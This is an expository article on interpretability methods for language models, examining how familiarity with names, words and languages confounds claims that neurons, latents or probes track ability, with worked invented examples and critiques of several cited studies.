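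Ferrando and colleagues used half of their names to choose latents, 10% to settle details such as the strength of an intervention, and 40% for testing. They split the data by name, which matters when each name appears in several questions. If one question about LeBron James is used to select the latents and another to test them, the test may show only that the latents respond to his name.

### Do special neurons appear only where there is ability?

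Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, used separate items in an early test of whether a model has special neurons only for tasks it can do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, which was already an old model, three tasks from psycholinguistics:

- In the sound-shape task, the model had to match invented words to shapes. People tend to associate words like "takete" with spiky shapes and words like "maluma" with round ones.
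- In the sound-gender task, it had to continue sentences about people with invented names. English speakers are more likely to take "Pelcra" for a woman than "Pelcrad".
- The implicit causality task used ordinary names and verbs. In "Gary scared Anna because…", people expect the reason to concern Gary, but in "Gary feared Anna because…", they expect it to concern Anna.

Duan and colleagues had 20, 16 and 32 pairs of items for the three tasks, and used half of the material to select neurons and half to test them. They scored each item by subtracting the model's logit (its raw score) for the wrong word from its logit for the expected word. A difference of zero means no preference between the two words, and a difference of 0.60 means that the expected word has a probability of about 65% when only those two are compared.

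They then took the 5 and the 50 neurons that pushed hardest towards the expected word on the selection items. On the test items, they either set these neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and did the same to random neurons for comparison:

| Average score on test items | Sound-shape | Sound-gender | Implicit causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 set to zero | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
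| Top 50 set to zero | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random 50 set to zero | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Top 5 doubled | −0.25 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 doubled | −0.38 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| Random 50 doubled | −0.15 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The intact GPT-2-XL showed the human pattern on implicit causality (p < .001), narrowly missed significance on sound-gender (p = .053), and did not show the pattern on sound-shape. On the two tasks where the model showed some ability, removing the top 50 neurons nearly eliminated the pattern and doubling their activations strengthened it, while doing the same to random neurons made little difference. Duan and colleagues conclude that specific neurons support the abilities GPT-2-XL has, and that it has no specialised neurons for the abilities it lacks.

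The design's strength on the question of familiarity is that the sound-shape and sound-gender tasks both use invented words, so novel words alone can't explain why the chosen neurons helped in one and not in the other. The implicit causality task doesn't offer this control, because its words are familiar and the model is also good at it.

But the comparison rests on very little data. The p-value of .053 comes from a one-sided test on 16 items, and a two-sided test would give about .11. The gap between the two invented-word tasks is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.32, so it isn't clear that the model was better at one than the other. Duan and colleagues also judged ability for each task as a whole, although the sound-gender scores varied so much that, if they roughly followed a bell curve, the model preferred the wrong word on about a third of the items.

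The method of choosing neurons also makes the result less surprising. For each neuron n, Duan and colleagues computed

score(n) = sum over selection items of aₙ × (slope of log(p(expected) / p(wrong)) with respect to aₙ)

where aₙ is the neuron's activation and p is the probability the model gives to a word. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the slope is 0.05, the item contributes 0.1. Setting that neuron to zero should lower the log ratio by about 0.1, and doubling it should raise the ratio by about 0.1. The score is thus already an estimate of what the interventions will do. The separate test items add the information that the push carries over to new sentences. On a task the model fails, one would hardly expect it to carry over, since a consistent push towards the right answer would normally produce right answers, unless other neurons cancelled it.

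The t-values that Duan and colleagues report for the two halves of the sound-shape items also don't fit the means, but they would if the halves were swapped. Random interventions barely changed the scores on the other two tasks, and they left this one between −0.12 and −0.18, so the intact model's true score on the test items was probably −0.15, not 0.13. If so, zeroing the top 50 neurons removes the model's preference and doubling them strengthens it, as in the other tasks, except that here the preference is in the wrong direction. With only 20 items, this is just a hint that influential neurons may exist whether or not the model has the ability.

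Even the label "unable" is doubtful here, since GPT-2-XL may have failed because it could not use arbitrary letters as answers. It had to answer the sound-shape questions with "A" or "B" because "spiky" is more than one token, whereas the other two tasks apparently called for "he" or "she". Duan and colleagues swapped the letters between items, which prevents a preference for "A" from being mistaken for ability, but that doesn't help a model that cannot follow the format.

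It is still unclear whether the result holds in current models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger ablation study, with 46 tasks and six models. Removing the neurons selected for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. After the ablations, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. This supports the idea that some neurons matter mainly for one kind of task. But the study doesn't replicate the work of Duan and colleagues, who asked what happens when the model lacks the ability.

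Neuron effects may also change with model size. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons linked to the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) reduced performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium.

### The cost of keeping only clear cases

Strict labels exclude many questions that the model usually gets right. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of getting all ten sampled answers right, so the rule drops two in five such questions. At 80% correct, the rule drops almost nine in ten. Cavus and colleagues started with 2,000 questions per dataset and do not report how many survived. They acknowledge that their labelling left fewer samples, and suggest that this is one reason their interventions had smaller effects than those in the original study of hallucination neurons.

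The remaining items also tend to be easier. Von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if all three of their models gave suitable answers, then cut the set from 1,630 to 1,486 through human review and balancing. The final set includes questions such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Such questions are suitable for studying how models contradict things they know, but a probe that works on them may fail on facts that a model only partly knows.

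A probe's score will usually look better on the extremes than on all the items, because the researcher has removed the hardest cases to classify. Researchers can check the finished probe by running it on the discarded middle items. If it tracks ability, its output should rise with the share of correct answers, so a question the model answers correctly eight times out of ten should score higher than one it answers correctly twice. Brzezinka also reported results for three cut-offs (five, at least four and at least three correct answers out of five), which lets readers see whether a finding depends on the choice of cut-off.

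Strict rules can also make the familiarity problem worse. The facts a model gets right ten times out of ten are likely to be those that appeared most often in its training data, and many of those it never gets right will be obscure. Dropping everything in between makes the labels more reliable but probably also widens the gap in familiarity between the two groups.

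## Crossing familiarity with ability in a four-cell design

To find out whether a unit's activation varies with familiarity or ability, a researcher can cross familiar and unfamiliar inputs with right and wrong answers in a four-cell design.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 400 questions, of which half are familiar, and gets half of them right. The last two columns give the average activations of two neurons:

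| | Questions | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 160 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Familiar, wrong | 40 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar, right | 40 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neuron A responds only to familiarity, and neuron B only to whether the answer is right. But if we compare all the right answers with all the wrong ones, we can't tell the neurons apart. Neuron A averages (160 × 1.6 + 40 × 1.0) / 200 = 1.48 on right answers and (40 × 1.6 + 160 × 1.0) / 200 = 1.12 on wrong ones, a difference of 0.36. Neuron B averages 1.36 on right answers and 1.00 on wrong ones, which is also a difference of 0.36. If we instead compare right and wrong answers separately within the familiar and unfamiliar questions, the difference in each group is 0 for neuron A and 0.36 for neuron B.

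Familiarity alone also predicts success well here. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the chance that only the right one is familiar is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The chance that they are equally familiar is 32%, and then a guess is correct half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so a probe could reach 0.80 on these questions without detecting anything about ability.

Researchers sometimes try to isolate an ability by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly and comparing them with other text. This makes the problem worse, because removing the questions the model gets wrong also removes most of the unfamiliar ones. Familiar questions make up 50% of the original set but 80% of the correct answers, and neuron A's average rises from 1.30 to 1.48 after filtering.

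### Controlling for familiarity

The simplest remedy is to stratify by familiarity, computing the right-minus-wrong difference separately at each level and averaging the results. This gives 0 for neuron A and 0.36 for neuron B, but the estimates are less precise than the raw ones. If neuron B's activations have a standard deviation of 1.5 within every cell, the raw comparison gives a t of 2.4 and the stratified one gives 1.9, because each level compares 160 questions with only 40. The two small cells limit the precision, so adding more famous names that the model gets right would hardly help.

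Stratifying fails if a cell is empty or the levels are too broad. "Familiar" might include a name with a thousand mentions in the training text and one with a million. Right answers will probably be more common for names with more mentions, so neuron A would show a difference between right and wrong answers even within that level.

A researcher can match each right answer with a wrong answer of about equal familiarity and drop the unmatched questions. In the example, this leaves 40 questions in each cell and removes 240 of the 400. Familiarity no longer predicts success in the remaining set, so the researcher can train any kind of probe on it. But the remaining questions may be unusual. A model may fail on a familiar question because the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. And if it guesses one in five unfamiliar questions correctly, all 40 of its right answers on the 200 unfamiliar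 questions could be lucky guesses. Repeated sampling matters most for these two cells.

Reweighting keeps every question but changes how much each one counts. If each familiar right answer counts as 0.625 questions and each familiar wrong answer as 2.5, both cells have a total weight of 100. If we reweight the unfamiliar questions the same way, neuron A averages 1.30 on both right and wrong answers. But if a small cell had 4 questions instead of 40, each would have to count as 25, and one mislabeled question could decide the result.

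A regression can estimate both effects at once:

activation = b₀ + b₁ × right + b₂ × familiar + b₃ × (right × familiar)

Here "right" and "familiar" each equal 1 or 0. The last term is the interaction, which lets the effect of being right differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Neurons A and B both have b₀ = 1.0. Neuron A also has b₂ = 0.6, neuron B also has b₁ = 0.36, and all their other coefficients are zero.

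Suppose a third neuron averages 1.45 on familiar questions that the model gets right and 1.0 in the other three cells. Its raw difference is again 0.36. The regression gives b₃ = 0.45 and b₁ = 0, so the neuron's average activation differs between right and wrong answers only when the question is familiar. The neuron might help the model recall memorised answers, but it shows no sign of competence on unfamiliar questions. Without the interaction term, the regression would give an effect of 0.225 for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, although the actual effects are 0.45 and 0.

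Regression also works with a graded measure, such as the logarithm of the number of mentions, but it assumes a particular shape for the relationship. It also gives estimates for combinations of familiarity and success that the data barely cover.

A related approach removes the unwanted property from the activations before training a probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length. Its probe uses the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's code will pass the tests. On 444 tasks, its AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. The control subtracts from each activation coordinate the value predicted by a linear fit on prompt length. A researcher could do the same with log familiarity, but a flexible classifier might still recover familiarity from any nonlinear pattern that remains.

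All of these remedies depend on measuring familiarity accurately, and even small errors weaken them considerably. If one in ten of the familiarity labels in the example is wrong, at random, stratifying by them still leaves neuron A with a difference of about 0.17, nearly half of the original 0.36. If one in five is wrong, the remaining difference is 0.26, almost three quarters of the original.

### Measuring familiarity

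If a model's training text is public, as Pythia's is, a researcher can count how often a name or phrase occurs in it. The count for a person can be too high because other people share the name, as with "Wilson Brown", or too low because some sentences use a nickname, such as "MJ" for Michael Jordan. For questions about facts, it may be better to count how often the name appears near the answer.

For most models, researchers have to use a proxy for familiarity, such as how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Different proxies agree only loosely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three: 2024 page views, mentions in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in a knowledge graph that point to the entity. Page views had a correlation of 0.34 with mentions and 0.26 with graph links, and mentions had a correlation of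 0.41 with graph links. In the example above, a familiar/unfamiliar label that is wrong for one question in five still has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Matching on page views could therefore leave much of the confound in place.

The proxy also has to suit the model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* measures popularity by views on Polish Wikipedia. In Bielik and PLLuM, two model families with extra training on Polish, a familiarity score from the activations rose with page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although their scores still separated real names from invented ones. These models may not represent degrees of familiarity with Polish names, or Polish page views may be a poor measure of what was in their training data.

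Popularity does not always go with accuracy either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities into three popularity bands by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 could produce 34% of the known facts about entities in the least popular band and 47% in the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. Both shares rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout. Which cells contain many examples therefore depends on the model and on what the researcher counts as ability.

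Another measure is the model's own likelihood, the probability it assigns to a text, usually averaged over tokens. This measure needs no outside data. Text that appeared many times in training tends to get a high probability, but so does anything the model can work out. For example, a model that can add will give a high probability to a correct sum that never appeared in its training data.

Treating the probability of the right answer as familiarity would therefore over-correct. If a one-token right answer has a probability above 50%, it is the model's top choice, so a model that always gives its top choice will be right, and there will be no wrong answers to match with these right ones. Among the remaining questions, matching would remove much of the difference in ability that the researcher wanted to study, and neuron B could look irrelevant.

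The number of times a fact appears in the training text is a cause of ability. Still, a model can recall one fact and not another that appears equally often, and the activation of a unit used for recall should differ between them too. Controlling for the count leaves less data to analyze but preserves this difference. Controlling for the probability of the right answer, however, removes some of the effect, because a high probability is partly a result of ability.

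A method in Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, shows how the two are mixed together. They split a token's final score into a baseline and an item-specific part:

score = (average state · token's output weights) + (this prompt's deviation from the average · token's output weights)

The dot means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The baseline is the score the token would get from the average prompt, and it is linked to how common the token is. In an invented example, a model is asked where a painter was born, and the right answer is Kielce, a mid-sized Polish city. "Warsaw" has a baseline of 3.0 and an item-specific score of 1.5, while "Kielce" has 1.0 and 3.0. The totals are 4.5 and 4.0, so the model answers "Warsaw", although the evidence specific to the painter favours "Kielce". An answer's overall probability combines both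 parts. But token frequency leaves much unexplained. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction linked to it, the models' choices shifted, but the right answer rarely ranked first.

Likelihood has a further problem with open-ended questions. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCIURus* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the content of an answer with uncertainty about its form. A model that splits its probability between "the US" and "America" will give neither a very high probability, even if it is sure of the country. The likelihood of the question, before any answer, is a safer measure. But even this may reflect ability, since a model that understands chess will predict the wording of chess questions more easily. If a unit's effect disappears only when the researcher controls for likelihood, the result is ambiguous.

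Dates give the clearest evidence of novelty, because a model can't have read about an event that took place after its training data ended. But questions about such events are mostly ones the model gets wrong. Newly published maths or programming problems are more useful because the model may be able to solve them, and unfamiliar problems that the model can solve are usually the hardest to find. New items can still resemble old ones, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of their recent song titles may overlap with text the models had seen.

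### A recognition signal that the model uses

Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by a simple difference:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them and did not measure familiarity separately. In the 400-question example, a latent that was active on every familiar question and on no unfamiliar one would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though it did not respond to ability.

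They then looked for latents that worked across players, films, cities and songs. They ranked latents by their lowest score on the four types and kept the top one. A latent that scored 0.6 on all four types would therefore rank above one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.2 on the fourth. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. This removes latents that respond to almost any text, but a familiarity latent could easily pass this filter because names make up a small share of tokens.

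The top-scoring latents separated known from unknown names across all four entity types, and the best of them were in the middle layers. This rules out a detector for basketball players but does little to rule out a detector for familiarity, since a film can be familiar in the same way as a player or a city. The most informative prompt may be the misspelled "Michael Joordan", which activates the "unknown" latent. If the model can still say which sport he plays, it is answering correctly about an unfamiliar string, and many such misspellings could help fill the missing cell.

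Ferrando and colleagues tested what the signal does by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made the model refuse almost every question, and strengthening the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals. Removing the "unknown" direction from every part of the model that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in larger models.

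These interventions were strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. The model's response also didn't change steadily with strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. At moderate strengths, it answered that it had no such information, but at one higher strength it called him a professional soccer player.

The latents also affected attention. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the place where the model gives its answer, and these heads attended more to known names. Strengthening the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even when the name was known, and strengthening the "known" latent increased it. So the signal helps control recall but doesn't contain the facts. When the "known" latent was strengthened, the model stopped refusing a question about the invented Wilson Brown and made up an answer.

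Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a similar mechanism. Its "can't answer" features (internal signals much like latents) are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for a name it recognises, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it replies to a question about him that it can't find a record of him. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named an apparently random sport instead.

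The same mechanism can produce mistakes about familiar names. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Its recognition features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer. This question fits the familiar-but-wrong cell well because the model recognised the name and answered without the fact it needed. The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

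Familiarity is a confound for the claim that a unit helps the model recall facts. A unit that is equally active for a paper Karpathy wrote and one falsely attributed to him can't be what makes the answer right. But if a researcher is studying how a model decides whether to answer, familiarity is part of the mechanism, and comparing only equally familiar names would hide the unit that controls the decision.

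*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* gives further evidence that the familiarity signal affects whether a model refuses to answer. Shifting Gemma-4-12B's activations along a familiarity direction at a single layer raised its refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and the opposite shift lowered its refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. Familiarity can be a sensible basis for deciding whether to answer, since models often know more about names they have seen more frequently.

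A training experiment in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* points to the limits of this basis for refusing. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions where its wrong answers had little to do with the subject. The model declined 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of those where its mistakes were based on real associations, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. It also declined almost 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

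### Predicting success from the question alone

Some probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it starts answering. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the residual stream at the last token of the question. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new question by the position of its activation along that direction.

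They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects. Over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
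| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the transfer between subjects as evidence that models represent how likely they are to be right. Familiarity could explain much of the same pattern. Well-known cities, people and events all appear often in training data, and large numbers are rarer in text and harder to add. A familiarity signal would help little on GSM8K, where most problems use ordinary words and the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

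The most extreme scores in one model, Mistral 7B, fit this explanation. Among its right answers about birth years, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. The highest-scoring wrong answers included A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. Milne and Carter help separate familiarity from ability because the model was wrong about the more famous man and right about the less famous one, and in both cases the score seems to follow fame. But these are hand-picked extremes, and the probe may behave differently on ordinary questions. Replies of "I don't know" also clustered at the low end of the scale, so the direction may represent confidence, with familiarity as one of its sources.

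A larger test comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. LLaMA-3-8B gave wrong answers for 48% of the most-viewed subjects, so its data contain plenty of familiar questions with wrong answers. The researchers measured how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of mistake:

| Signal | Right answers vs. mistakes unrelated to the subject | Right answers vs. mistakes based on real associations |
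|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Classifier on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views do nearly as well as the classifiers on the unrelated mistakes, without using the model. On the association-based mistakes, page views are no better than guessing, and the classifiers lose most of their advantage over guessing. They score 0.65 and 0.69, which suggests that they pick up something besides popularity, but not much.

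The method of sorting the mistakes partly explains the drop. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the mistake association-based. This selects mistakes that resemble right answers internally, so a probe of the internal states was bound to do worse on them. Sorting the mistakes by page views instead would be closer to a four-cell design.

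*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* used a regression to predict errors from page views and subject area. Adding a familiarity score from the activations improved the prediction for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). The score may contain information about ability, but it could also improve the prediction just by measuring the model's familiarity with a name better than page views do.

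Teplica and colleagues studied where such confidence comes from. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. They then damaged or restored parts of eight models and compared the effects on the answers and the probe's predictions. The two mostly changed together, and Teplica and colleagues conclude that for factual questions, confidence and answers come from the same parts of a model.

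This would favour an explanation based on ability, but their tests can't rule out familiarity. In one test, they erased the subject's name from the input and then restored the activations one place at a time. Erasing the name removes both the facts and the sense of recognition, so we would expect both to return together. They also left out questions that the model got confidently wrong, such as which instrument the jazz trumpeter Terence Blanchard plays, because there was no correct answer to restore. Those questions could have separated the two explanations. But when the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the correct answer less likely and raised the probe's confidence. They often saw this when the question contained the answer.

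Controlling for familiarity doesn't control for every property of a question that predicts success. A model may be better at geography than at history, for instance. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained and tested a correctness probe on LLaMA-3-8B with ParaRel, a set of factual questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.89 when the training and test questions covered the same subject areas, and 0.70 when they didn't. The size of this problem depends on the dataset. *FactCheckmate* (2024) reports that a classifier given only the paper's questions was right about half the time.

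### Languages

Two of the four cells are nearly empty for languages, because models are rarely good at a language they have seldom seen or bad at one that makes up much of their training data.

Tang and colleagues proposed a widely used way of finding language-specific neurons in 2024. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each language, turned these rates into shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

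entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

Here q is a language's share. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Thai tokens and 2% of tokens in each of three other languages. The shares are 0.87 for Thai and 0.043 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.53. If the neuron were equally active in all four languages, the entropy would be 1.39. Low entropy therefore means the neuron responds mainly to one or a few languages. Tang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons they selected for a language mainly harmed the model's performance in that language.

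The entropy calculation uses no information about whether the model understands the text. A neuron that detects Thai script would have low entropy even in a model that could barely read Thai. The ablation shows that the neurons matter for processing the language, but they could be detecting the language and steering the output towards its words, without encoding grammar or vocabulary.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 languages and finds nine familiar ones that the model handles well, nine unfamiliar ones that it handles badly, and one in each of the other cells. Stratifying would compare nine languages with one at each level. If the unfamiliar language that the model handles well is Galician, the comparison would also depend on whether Galician is really unfamiliar to a model trained on a lot of Portuguese and Spanish. Thousands of extra Galician sentences wouldn't help, because they would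 still be from one language.

Extra training on a language doesn't separate the two properties either. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* compares two models before and after further training on Polish text. The correlation between the familiarity score and Polish page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The architecture stayed the same, so exposure to Polish changed the signal. But the training probably also improved the models' Polish, which would move the models straight from the unfamiliar-and-wrong cell to the familiar-and-right one.

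A researcher can instead hold the language fixed and compare Polish questions the model gets right with equally familiar ones it gets wrong. This can fill all four cells, but it tests a narrower claim about answering particular questions in Polish. Bielik-11B's accuracy ranged from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of Polish names to 68% for the most-viewed tenth, so about a third of its answers about the most-viewed names were wrong. Qwen3-14B reached only 16% for those names, so finding enough right answers would take many more questions.

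## Choosing the comparison inputs

A localizer finds units whose activations differ between two sets of inputs, so its result depends on the comparison set as much as on the target set. If a researcher compares French recipes with English news reports, the localizer will select units that respond to French, to food and to instructions. With English recipes as the comparison set, it should select only the units for French, and with French news reports, it will exclude those units. A unit that is equally active on both sets has a t-statistic near zero, so the localizer also leaves it out, even if the model needs it for both.

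### Sentences and non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same sentences and non-words that neuroscientists use to locate language regions in the brain. One sentence is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one string of non-words begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs".

They recorded the output of every layer at the last token, computed each unit's t-statistic with Welch's t-test, and selected the top 1% of units across all layers. Then they ablated these units, gave the model three language tests, and repeated the procedure with three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units.

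SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, while GLUE tests broader understanding, such as whether a review is positive. The averages over ten models were:

| | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| Top 0.125% of units ablated | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| Top 1% ablated | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Random 1% ablated | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

On BLiMP, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. Ablating the top 1% of units removes most of the model's advantage over guessing. The models differed a lot in how many units had to be ablated before their scores fell. Ablating 0.125% cut Gemma-2B's SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38% but left LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct at 80%. Gemma-2B also lost 14 points when AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated a random 1%, so some of its units seem to matter a great deal whether or not they respond to language.

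The ablated models could hardly produce text. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model in this state can't do any task given to it in words. The units are clearly important, but the ablation doesn't show which of the many differences between sentences and non-words they respond to.

### Could the language units be responding to familiarity?

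Non-words are unfamiliar as well as meaningless, so a unit that responds to familiar words would score highly in this comparison. The two sets also split into tokens differently. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and break up rare strings, so twelve non-words can take up far more tokens than twelve ordinary words. To keep the lengths similar, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every item off after 12 tokens. The input may therefore contain only the first few non-words of a string, and the last token, where they read the activations, may fall in the middle of one. In a sentence, the last token will more often fall at the end of a word, so the localizer could select units that respond to completed words.

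To see what the units respond to, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested them on four kinds of new items: sentences, scrambled sentences, "Jabberwocky" sentences and non-word strings. The scrambled sentences had the same words in an ungrammatical order. The Jabberwocky sentences kept the grammar but replaced the content words with made-up ones, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen". The non-word strings in this test were scrambled Jabberwocky, so they still contained a few real words such as "the" and "during".

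The human language network responds most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled Jabberwocky. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but random units did not. Sentences and scrambled sentences contain the same kinds of words, so familiarity with individual words can't explain a difference in response between them. The same is true of Jabberwocky and scrambled Jabberwocky.

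But this pattern comes from averaging over many units, which can hide what each one does. In this invented example, one unit responds only to real words and another only to grammatical order:

| | Word unit | Order unit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Scrambled words | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Jabberwocky | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Scrambled Jabberwocky | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average response looks like that of the brain's language network, although half of it comes from a unit that responds only to familiar words. Reporting each unit's response in all four conditions would reveal this.

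Even the order unit might not reflect knowledge of grammar, because scrambling a sentence also makes its word sequences rarer and each next word harder to predict. A unit that tracks predictability would respond more to sentences than to scrambled words, and more to Jabberwocky than to scrambled Jabberwocky.

Arithmetic equations and C++ code provide better evidence against the familiarity explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the number of tokens, and the language units still responded less to both than to sentences. Code and equations are common in the training data of most recent models, so a unit that responded to anything familiar should have responded strongly to them. A general familiarity signal is therefore unlikely, but the units could still be responding to familiar English words in particular, which would also produce a weak response to code.

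Several controls are still missing:

- Rare real words that split into as many tokens as the non-words would make it unnecessary to cut strings off partway. They would also show whether a word has to be familiar or only real.
- Text that is very familiar but contains no sentences, such as the days of the week or a website's menu, would separate exposure from grammar.
- Grammatical sentences with rare words and unusual topics would show whether the units respond to language the model has seldom seen. The researcher would have to check, with questions about the sentences, that the model understands them.

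### False beliefs and hard sums

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more comparisons from neuroscience. One targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. It compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or texts. In one belief story, a family leaves a tied game early and doesn't learn the final score. In one of the other stories, old books describe a country as prosperous, though a plague has since ruined its economy. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first is about a person's mistaken belief.

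The other comparison is between hard and easy arithmetic. Neuroscientists use it to locate the multiple demand network, a group of brain regions that become more active when many kinds of tasks get harder.

The results were mixed. The ten models averaged 37.5% on a four-option multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. Ablating the units from the arithmetic comparison lowered this to 34.3%, and ablating random units lowered it to 35.7%. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 40% to 32%, while random ablation raised it to 42%. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 49% to 40%, but random ablation lowered its score just as much. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 25% before any ablation, the same as guessing, so it showed no ability on this test that ablation could reduce.

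Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They kept the same stories and used 100 hard sums with numbers from 100 to 200 and 100 easy ones with numbers from 1 to 20. After averaging each unit's activations over all the tokens in a prompt, they set the 1% of units with the highest t-values to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed the 1% with the lowest t-values and 15 random draws of units.

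Ablating the top units didn't do significantly more damage than the control ablations on any of the six tests, three of social reasoning and three of mathematical or visual reasoning. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top units or random ones. On all three social tests, ablating the top units from the arithmetic comparison did more damage than ablating the top units from the stories.

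Jamaa and colleagues subtracted each unit's average activation on the easy sums from its average on the hard ones, so the units with the lowest t-values had higher activations on easy sums. They describe these bottom units as the least active, but a unit can have a low t and still be highly active. Because activations can be negative, a unit that averages −1 on easy sums and −5 on hard ones responds strongly to hard sums, yet it gets a very low t and ends up in the bottom group. The MATH result therefore shows that ranking units by the signed difference was a poor guide to which ones the model needed, not that inactive units do mathematics.

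Another weakness of the story comparison is that it uses only ten stories per set to choose among more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, the top 1% would have t-values above about 2.5 by chance. Many of the supposed theory-of-mind units could therefore be little better than randomly chosen ones, which would explain why ablating them had no special effect. The arithmetic comparison had ten times as many items, so it probably selected units that really do respond differently to its two sets.

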